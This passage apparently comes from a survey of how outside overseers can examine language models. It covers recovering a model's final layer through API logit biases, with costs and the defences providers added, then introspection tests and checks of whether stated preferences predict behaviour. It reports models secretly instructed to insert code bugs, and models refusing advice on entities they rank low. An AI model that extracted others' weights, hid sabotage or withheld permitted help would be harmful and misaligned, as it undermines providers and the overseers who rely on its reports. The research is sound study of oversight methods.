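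Carlini and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable in principle, though it can be smaller than it first appears. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard length, and only rotations and reflections are compatible with that step, which removes about half of the unknown numbers in $G$. They used this constraint to recover a more exact matrix for a model with 14 million parameters, but the calculation is too slow for large models. They also suggest using the low precision of stored weights, since companies often store each one in only 4 or 8 bits. Perhaps only one of the possible matrices $WG$ has entries that fit that format, but finding it could be very hard because problems of this type are NP-hard in general.

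Some facts about the layer are the same for every $G$. If one token's row is the sum of two others, this remains true in the recovered matrix. But the angles between rows can change, and the individual activations can't be identified.

This is less of a limitation than it seems. The overseer also obtains $G^{-1}g(p)$, the final activations for each prompt in scrambled form, and a linear probe can work with scrambled activations. A probe with weights $w$ on the true activations gives the same result as one with weights $G^{\top}w$ on the recovered ones:

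$$w \cdot g(p) = (G^{\top}w) \cdot \big(G^{-1}g(p)\big).$$

An outsider could therefore train a probe on the final layer, much as Mazeika and colleagues did with white-box access. Once the outsider knows the matrix, each new prompt requires only as many logits as there are hidden dimensions. For a dimension of 2,048, recovering them takes about 7,600 queries per prompt.

### What it cost and what the providers changed

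For OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues used a faster method than pure comparisons. The API, the interface through which customers' programs send queries, then reported the log probabilities of the top five tokens. They biased four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, which let them read four gaps from a single query. They estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper when the attacker can see log probabilities as well as set biases.

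| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were almost identical to the real ones after the researchers corrected for $G$. The researchers could also tell from the logits that both models use LayerNorm, one of two common ways of rescaling activations, because subtracting the average logit vector removes one dimension when a model uses LayerNorm.

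OpenAI has since changed its API so that biases no longer affect the reported log probabilities. This blocks the faster method but not the comparisons, which need only a bias and the winning token. Google also introduced defences. Matthew Finlayson, Swabha Swayamdipta and Xiang Ren independently discovered the same weakness.

A provider could block the comparisons too by replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens. A customer could still find the order of the tokens by forbidding the winner each time, but not the gaps between their scores. The provider could also mislead the customer. Carlini and colleagues added dimensions of random noise to GPT-2 Small, after which it appeared to have 1,024 dimensions. An outside overseer has to consider whether the provider might have done something similar.

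Even a perfect recovery covers very little of the network. In the largest LLaMA model tested, which has 65 billion parameters, the final matrix accounts for about 0.4% of the weights.

### Fitting a map to odd-one-out answers

Logits show what a model is about to output, but an overseer may also want to know which things it treats as alike. In an odd-one-out question, the respondent sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as choosing the most similar pair among them.

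To turn people's answers into a map, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, give each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative, and take the similarity of two objects to be the dot product $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. The chance that a respondent pairs $i$ with $j$ and leaves out $k$ is

$$P(i, j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

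This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to three, with similarities in place of utilities.

Suppose a map has two dimensions, food and redness. A tomato is at (1, 1.5), milk at (1.5, 0), lipstick at (0, 1.5) and a table at (0, 0). The tomato then has a similarity of 1.5 to milk and 2.25 to lipstick, and all the other similarities are zero.

| Objects shown | Most likely pair | Its probability | Probability of tomato and milk |
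|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, milk, table | tomato and milk | 69% | 69% |
| Tomato, milk, lipstick | tomato and lipstick | 63% | 30% |

The third object changes which dimension matters, even though the objects' positions stay the same. Asking about each object alongside many different others therefore reveals many of its features.

Zheng and colleagues fit the map by choosing coordinates that make the answers likely while penalizing the sum of all the coordinates. The penalty pushes most coordinates to nearly zero. The researchers started with 90 dimensions and discarded those whose coordinates had all shrunk to nearly zero, leaving 49. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) also estimates how uncertain each coordinate is. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values clearly above zero on it, which left 44 dimensions on average.

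The main dataset covers 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini, which form more than a billion triplets. Zheng and colleagues had human answers to 1.45 million of them, or one in about 730. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. For $m$ objects and $d$ dimensions, with coordinates rounded to $k + 1$ levels, the error rate on new triplets will be less than $\epsilon$ above the error rate on the fitted ones, with probability $1 - \delta$, if the number of answers is at least

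$$\frac{m\,d\,\ln(k+1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With 44 dimensions, five levels, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives 6.6 million answers. In practice, about 1.5 million were enough to fit a map that predicted 63.8% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33%, and no method could do better than about 67.3%, because people often disagree about the same triplet.

### What the answers do not determine

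The answers depend only on dot products, and rotating the whole map leaves those unchanged. If $X$ is the table of coordinates and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(XR)(XR)^{\top} = XX^{\top}.$$

The answers alone don't determine which directions are the real dimensions. The ban on negative coordinates and the penalty on large ones rule out most rotations, but these are assumptions about what a good map looks like. The answers also can't reveal a feature that every object shares equally, because it adds the same amount to all three similarities. For example, if every object in the set is an animal, the answers can't reveal a dimension for being an animal, however many questions are asked.

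Repeating the fit shows how well the assumptions determine the solution. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the same data from 20 random starting points. On average, 87% of the dimensions in one fit closely matched a dimension in another, compared with 81% for the older method. The two methods predicted held-out choices equally well, so accuracy did not reveal this difference.

Researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it and thinking of a description, so the names are a further interpretation. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for 66 dimensions fitted to human judgments. "Food-related" is clear enough, but "decay-related or grainy" and "oriented or many things" suggest that some dimensions don't correspond to a single concept.

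### Maps from language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI systems in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collecting 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about the same 1,854 objects. By then the human dataset had grown to a similar size, with 12,340 participants, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

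The systems were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), each system's answers gave a stable map with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The maps closely resembled the human one and matched activity patterns in brain regions that respond to particular categories, including faces and places. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) adds that multimodal models made choices closer to people's than the other models did.

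These results are good evidence that the two systems answer such questions in an orderly, human-like way. But a map's similarity to a human brain doesn't show that it describes the activations of the network that produced the answers. Results from a single task also can't show whether different questions would produce the same map.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested both points on a smaller scale. They built maps of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from three tasks: listing each item's features, choosing which of two items was more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. They then measured how much of the variation in one map's distances could be explained by another map.

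| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human maps agreed well with each other, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans. The highest agreement between GPT-3's maps only equalled the lowest agreement between human maps. Still, GPT-3's triplet map predicted 78% of its held-out triplet answers, slightly more than the 75% for people. As with preferences, high accuracy within one task is weak evidence that the result holds in another.

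Suresh and colleagues also compared GPT-3's maps with word representations taken from its activations. The map from the feature task accounted for 66% of the variation in these representations, while the triplet map accounted for at most about half. They conclude that language models may have no stable core of concepts, because a word's meaning in a model depends heavily on the surrounding text.

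A narrower explanation is that GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a numerical scale, since its worst results all involve the ratings. Ku and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's underlying ability from its performance on a particular form of question. If the scale was the problem, the result is partly an argument for using comparisons instead of ratings. But that wouldn't explain why the features and triplets agreed less for GPT-3 than for people. Having models reason step by step made their maps more like human ones, but made only some models more consistent across tasks. GPT-3 is also an old model, and 30 items from two very different categories are a limited test. An overseer who wants to rely on a newer model's map should build it from at least two tasks and keep only what they share.

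### Follow-up questions in place of activations

Sometimes an overseer wants activations only to predict something else, such as whether an answer is correct. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, make such predictions without recovering the activations. After a model answers a question, they ask it about 50 follow-up questions that it must answer "yes" or "no", such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" They record the probability of "yes" for each question, add some measures of confidence, and use these numbers in place of activations. A linear model, trained on examples where the right answer is known, then predicts whether a new answer is correct.

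They report the results as AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (CodeContests), where GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct:

| Task and model | Follow-up questions | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
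| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| CodeContests, GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These scores are useful, but with an AUROC of 0.73, the predictor still ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one about a quarter of the time.

Because the LLaMA 3 models have open weights, Sam and colleagues could compare the method with a linear predictor trained on the models' activations. The predictor based on follow-up questions often did better on questions with open-ended answers, and it also carried over better to new data. When trained on one set of questions (SQuAD) and tested on another (Natural Questions), the predictor based on follow-up questions scored 0.90, while the one based on activations scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

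The model computes its replies from its activations, so this result doesn't show that the replies contain more information. The comparison used activations from only one position, and a predictor with thousands of inputs can easily overfit, while one with fifty is less prone to it. Each follow-up question also makes the model do further computation about its answer, which the original activations don't include.

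The same method could detect tampering. The researchers gave some copies of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to insert bugs into code, and a linear model identified the affected copies with 100% and 99% accuracy. For copies told to answer factual questions wrongly, accuracy was 93% and 87%. The follow-up answers could also distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly, which would help a customer check whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

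In a test with GPT-3.5, estimating the probabilities from repeated answers lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

All these predictions require the overseer to already have labelled examples to learn the pattern from, either correct and incorrect answers or copies with and without the hidden instructions. The predictor also doesn't show why the pattern exists. Sam and colleagues treat the replies as abstract numbers and don't claim that a "yes" to a question about bias is evidence about bias. Two networks with very different activations could give the same 50 replies.

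### Why deeper layers are harder

To recover the final layer, the overseer relied on knowing in advance that the logits are a linear function of the last activations, though it knew neither the number of dimensions nor any of the matrix's entries. It could also add a known amount directly to the quantity being measured. Neither condition holds one layer further down, because the network computes $g(p)$ through many non-linear steps and a logit bias acts only after all of them.

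Knowing the final activations for many prompts isn't enough to recover the earlier layers, because many different sets of earlier layers could produce the same activations. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond one layer.

Researchers have recovered all the layers of some much smaller networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. These networks are linear except at the points where a unit switches on or off, and researchers can find those points by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this doesn't work for large language models. The models' inputs are tokens, which can't be changed slightly, and their units usually lack the sharp switching point of a ReLU. The models also contain attention and normalisation steps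 that existing methods can't handle, are far larger, and report their outputs with limited precision.

To extend the method to deeper layers, an outsider would need to know how those layers relate to the output and be able to adjust their activations by known amounts. White-box access makes both possible, but an overseer who has it can read the activations directly, although what the activations represent would still be unknown.

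## Asking a model to compare its own internal states

An overseer with white-box access can also change a model's activations and then ask the model about the change. The overseer knows the right answer and can score the reply, which is rarely possible with questions about preferences or beliefs. If a model can't report a change of known size, there is little reason to trust its reports about states that nobody can check.

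### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced this kind of test and found that some Claude models could detect an altered state some of the time. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. For a concept such as origami, they recorded the model's activations for that word at one layer and subtracted the average for a set of unrelated words. For an abstract concept such as betrayal, they took the average for sentences about betrayal and subtracted the average for sentences with a contrasting meaning. Either way, the result is a concept vector $v$, a list of 4,096 numbers that they scaled to length 1. To inject the concept, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations $h$ at chosen words:

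$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The researchers choose the strength $\alpha$, and the remaining layers then process the altered activations as usual.

In the simplest test, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a "thought" at a certain sentence and asked whether it had detected one. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than for "YES". Injecting a concept at the first layer (layer 0) with a strength of 5 narrowed the gap by 3.19 on average. Detection accuracy was 97.3% after adjusting for the model's usual preference for "NO".

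But the same injections narrowed the gap by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost exactly the same size and had a correlation of 0.999. The injection made "YES" more likely whatever the question was, so the 97.3% is not evidence that the model detected anything.

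### Comparing two strengths

Hahami and colleagues therefore injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They compared the logits for "1" and "2", then swapped the strengths and asked again. As a simple model of the reply, suppose that

$$\text{logit}(1) - \text{logit}(2) = b + c\,(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2),$$

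where $b$ is a preference for one position or sentence and $c$ is the model's sensitivity to strength. A bias towards "yes" doesn't appear in the formula, because neither answer is a "yes". If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the difference is 1.4 when the first sentence has the strength of 7 and 0.6 after the swap. The model would answer "1" both times and be right once. The researchers also measured $b$ without any injection and subtracted it, which leaves 0.4 and −0.4, so both answers count as correct.

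They ran a related test with ten sentences, only one of which had an injection. They put the injection in each position in turn, so the model could not identify the injected sentence from its content or its place in the list.

| Question | Layer | Strength | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two is stronger? | 3 | 7 against 3 | 83% | 50% |
| Which of two is stronger? | 3 | 6 against 2 | 73% | 50% |
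| Which of two is stronger? | 15 to 30 | all pairs | 47% | 50% |
| Which of ten has the injection? | 2 | 5 | 88% | 10% |
| Which of ten has the injection? | 4 | 8 | 65% | 10% |
| Which of ten has the injection? | 11 to 20 | all | 10% or less | 10% |

Each accuracy figure for a single layer and pair of strengths comes from 600 judgments, too many for 83% to be luck. Accuracy was higher when the strengths were further apart. But the model succeeded only when the injection was in roughly the first third of its 32 layers.

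To find out why, the researchers traced the signal after injecting a concept at layer 2 into one of five sentences. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one word's position to another's. In every trial, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most towards the altered sentence. The researchers also applied the model's final matrix to the activations at earlier layers to see which answer was forming. The leading answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that attention carries a signal from the altered sentence to the end of the prompt, and that later layers gradually turn it into an answer. An injection at layer 20 comes too late for this process.

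They also found that the disturbance fades as it passes through the network, but this is a less convincing explanation for the late failures, because a disturbance injected late has fewer layers left to pass through. Another possible reason is that activations in such networks usually grow with depth, so a strength of 5 is a smaller relative change at layer 20 than at layer 2.

The mechanism also suggests a simpler explanation of the successes. If an injection draws attention to a sentence, the model may name that sentence whatever the question is. Swapping the strengths doesn't remove this bias, which moves with the stronger injection. An overseer could test for it by asking which sentence has the weaker injected thought, or which sentence is more cheerful. If the model still names the sentence with the stronger injection, its answers show that injections affect its output, but not that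 it can compare them.

### Training the ability

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended the tests to more models. When the researchers picked the best layer and strengths for each model, untrained Gemma 4 models did well on abstract concepts. The smallest, with about 2 billion parameters, identified the stronger injection about 85% of the time, and the largest, with 26 billion, about 95%.

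The researchers then fine-tuned three Llama models on the ten-sentence task. Each training example had an injection at a random sentence, layer and strength, and the model learned to output the number of the altered sentence. None of the examples involved comparing strengths, so the strength-comparison task tested whether the training would transfer. The table gives averages over all the layers and strengths tested, for concepts that were not in the training data.

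| Model | Ten sentences, before | Ten sentences, after | Two strengths, before | Two strengths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The gains on the trained task are large, especially for the smallest model, and they depend on what the researchers inject. Llama 1B reached only 14.9% when they trained it with random noise instead of concept vectors.

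The evidence for transfer is much weaker. The paper emphasises that Llama 1B rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept. This is a rise from well below chance to about chance, since the strengths are swapped halfway through each trial and a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. At 30.2%, Llama 1B usually chose the weaker injection, so an overseer who reversed its answers would have done better before the training than after it.

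Training raised Llama 1B's best result for any layer and pair of strengths from 49.9% to 100%, but the average was near 50%, so other combinations stayed at or below chance. Some of the low scores may be errors. For Llama 8B trained on noise, the main results give 44.1% on the strength comparison, but an appendix gives 10.0%. Another appendix treats the correlation of 0.999 as evidence of real detection, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

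### Sensing a disturbance or sensing something odd

An injection makes a model's state unusual, but so does a strange prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference. Some trials had an injection and some had nothing unusual. In a third kind, the activations were left unaltered, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

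When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected some injections and rarely reported one on normal trials. But they often reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two answers and failed with three.

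The false reports in the two-answer version are the stronger evidence, because the models reported a change to the text as a change to their activations. The models may have failed with three answers partly because the question was harder, particularly for Qwen, which also stopped reporting most injections. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two answers doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They couldn't repeat the test on Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations.

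They did not test the comparison of strengths, but it meets one of their two requirements for evidence of introspection, that the model can't work out the answer from its input. The same two sentences appear in both halves of a trial, and only the injection changes. In another experiment they examined, models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. That experiment fails the requirement because a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well.

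The other requirement is that the model represents its state as its own, instead of merely being affected by it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in a richer sense, and a similar rule could compare strengths. An accurate rule would be enough for many of an overseer's purposes, if it responded to the right thing. One test is to put an injected sentence next to one that is odd only in its text, and ask the model which has the injection.

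An overseer would also want to know what the disturbance is about. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 and 50 trials without one. But the models named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, even with lenient grading. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

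The models' wrong guesses didn't resemble the right answer, as they should have if the models could detect part of the content. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped each injection when the prompt ended, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. An injection that continues during the reply pushes the model to talk about the concept, which sometimes produces the right answer.

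Their controls show that questions about plain facts don't catch every bias towards "yes". Injections rarely made either model say that humans can breathe underwater. But at many layers, the models said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the layers where Qwen reported its own injections most distinctly, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias.

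Two claims survive these criticisms. Even a small model can use the trace left by an early disturbance to pick out the affected sentence, and some larger models report injections more often than a bias towards "yes" can explain. Neither result gives an overseer good reason to ask a model which of two goals is more active inside it, because the answer would depend on content that the models seem unable to report. It is also unknown whether models can sense unusual states that arise without an injection.

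### Comparing reported weights with choices

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about the weights that govern their decisions, which are more useful to an overseer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Every character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

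The experiment then had three steps:

1. Ask the model for 50 new choices per character and fit a logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry model with each option's score written as a weighted sum of its attributes. The fitted weights had a correlation of 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o mini) with the random ones, so the training had worked.
2. In separate conversations, show the model ten more pairs per character and ask how heavily it is weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. Average the ten reports.
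3. Compare the reported weights with the fitted ones.

The researchers then gave the models introspection training, using the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of accurate reports. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested 100 new characters whose weights they had not trained into the models. For these, the models relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal.

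| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, without the trained weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, before introspection training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after introspection training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before introspection training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after introspection training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

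For normally distributed weights, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, and a correlation of 0.74 means 77%. The reports are therefore informative but far from a substitute for the choices. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The first row of the table is a control. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, which were random and so couldn't be guessed from common sense. The models also never saw their own choices when they reported. But the training on choices may have given them a stored fact about each character, which they could recall without examining how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

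The results for new characters are more relevant to ordinary models but harder to interpret. Most people's idea of a good cereal would match Jean Valjean's fairly well, so an outsider might guess these weights too. The model could have improved after training partly because it learned what kind of numbers the researchers wanted. A useful control would be to test whether a different model can guess the weights just as accurately.

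### Stated reasons for single decisions

Knowing one's weights is different from knowing what decided a particular choice. The delivery agent with weights of 1 for speed and 3 for safety chose plan C (speed 5, safety 1) over plan D (speed 1, safety 2). The speed difference contributed 4 points in favour of C, and the safety difference contributed 3 points against it. The agent would be right to say that it gives safety more weight, even though speed decided this choice.

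In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied such reasons in four models without training any preferences into them. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. For each model and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its fitted weight times the difference between the two options' ratings, and the driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts.

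The regression predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, and the attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a new conversation to score each attribute's importance did no better, at 61.3%.

The 61.0% match rate falls between a random baseline of roughly 48% and a realistic maximum of about 80%. The maximum is below 100% because, when the regression predicts the wrong choice, the named attribute almost always favours the option the regression didn't predict, and so counts as a mismatch. The baseline estimates how often a model would match the driver if the ratings were drawn evenly and it named at random any attribute that favoured its choice. Some of these matches are automatic, because often only one attribute favours the chosen option. By this estimate, the stated reasons are better than random plausible reasons, but they cover less than half of the distance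 from the baseline to the maximum.

Some of the mismatches occurred because the top two contributions were nearly equal. Freedman and Toni also identified the driver using the model's actual choice instead of the predicted one. The named attribute then differed from the driver in 42% of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% where they were furthest apart. Reasoning before answering improved the match for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 14B in all three subjects. The match got worse for Ministral 3 14B, but for that model the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions.

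A mismatch could mean that the regression is wrong and the model's stated reason is right. To test this, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute that the regression identified as driving the choice changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models' choices also varied between repetitions and with the order of the attributes. But that affects both figures, so the difference is good evidence that the regression was more often right. An overseer who can run extra queries should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis, even from a model with no motive to mislead, and test it by removing the attribute and asking again.

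## Testing whether measured preferences predict behaviour

A delivery agent may consistently say it prefers parcels to arrive on time, yet drive no faster when a parcel is running late. An overseer who only checks the agent's answers against more of its answers would never notice. A better test is to estimate the agent's preferences from its comparisons, then see whether it acts on them in a situation where nobody asks what it prefers.

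Held-out accuracy measures how well a fitted preference predicts other comparisons in the same format, which are the easiest choices to predict. The preference may also predict choices in other forms, such as an answer to an open-ended question or a decision in a story. Mazeika and colleagues report that the larger language models answered open-ended questions with their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. Effort is harder to predict. If a system wants an outcome, it should work better when good work would bring that outcome about.

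### General principles and concrete cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. They asked 23 general questions about principles, then presented concrete cases that tested the same principles. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a case where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve into one person but not into two. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed between the general questions and the cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

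These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. GPT-4.1 had agreed to sacrifice one person for five, not two. Another general question was about whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, not about the model's own principles. Sampling error also adds to the average. With ten answers on each side and a true share of 50% in both, the observed shares would still differ by about 18 points on average.

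The answer format also affects the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the pairwise comparisons, because the forced choice had made it rank values even when it had no clear preference between them. But when models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few decisive answers were left.

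Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. If a stated ranking can't guide a model's choices even when it is in the model's instructions, it is unlikely to be what normally guides them.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

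Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that cases like the car are still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For the same amount of output, most models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

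In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers derived some from what models had written when they were free to write anything. Nearly every model liked the derived questions best. This may be partly because those questions were polished, since the models also preferred well-written questions. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Typically, a model would choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular kind 97% of the time.

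The model has to do the work it chooses. However, it still makes the choice by naming an option when asked, and it might name the same one if no work followed. Comparing its choices with and without the work would show whether having to do the work affects them. The results also don't show that a model does a tedious task badly when a user assigns it.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings given before a task also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model.

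A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in quality, and it may have little to do with the models' preferences. The tasks included counting from one to a billion, which models rated low and none could do well. A model that rated tasks by how well it expected to perform would produce the same correlation. To separate effort from difficulty, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only what depends on the result.

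### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether measured preferences predict behaviour in five frontier models from two unnamed companies. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of 72 potential donation recipients, five times per pair. It also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and for every model this ranking had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the one from the pairwise comparisons.

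The researchers then started new conversations in which a user asked for help. The table shows how closely the models' behaviour followed their rankings.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a lottery winner which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
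| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize would go to the entity | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, no significant correlation in two, negative in one |

The correlations for advice are less impressive than they look. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", which is almost the same question as where to donate. The request to divide $100,000 even included an instruction to give more to more useful entities. The correlations therefore show that the models' judgments carry over to a practical question, but provide little evidence about whether the models want those entities to have the money.

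The refusals are more interesting because nobody told the models to refuse. The researchers removed the wording that had pressed the models to comply, then repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. One model refused 1.3 million times. When the model ranked both entities in a pair low, it refused more often than the separate effects of the two low rankings would predict. A user unaware of these rankings would find the models less helpful about some entities than others.

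But controversy could explain both the rankings and the refusals. Developers train models to be careful with divisive subjects, and models may also rank divisive entities low. Three of the models gave reasons that fit this explanation, citing neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about the entities they ranked lowest and in 1% or 2% of refusals about those they ranked highest.

The reading questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular entity. The model with the correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. The correlation is high because each entity's accuracy is averaged over thousands of questions, which makes even a tiny difference consistent. Another model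 showed the opposite pattern, so there is no general tendency to work harder for a preferred cause.

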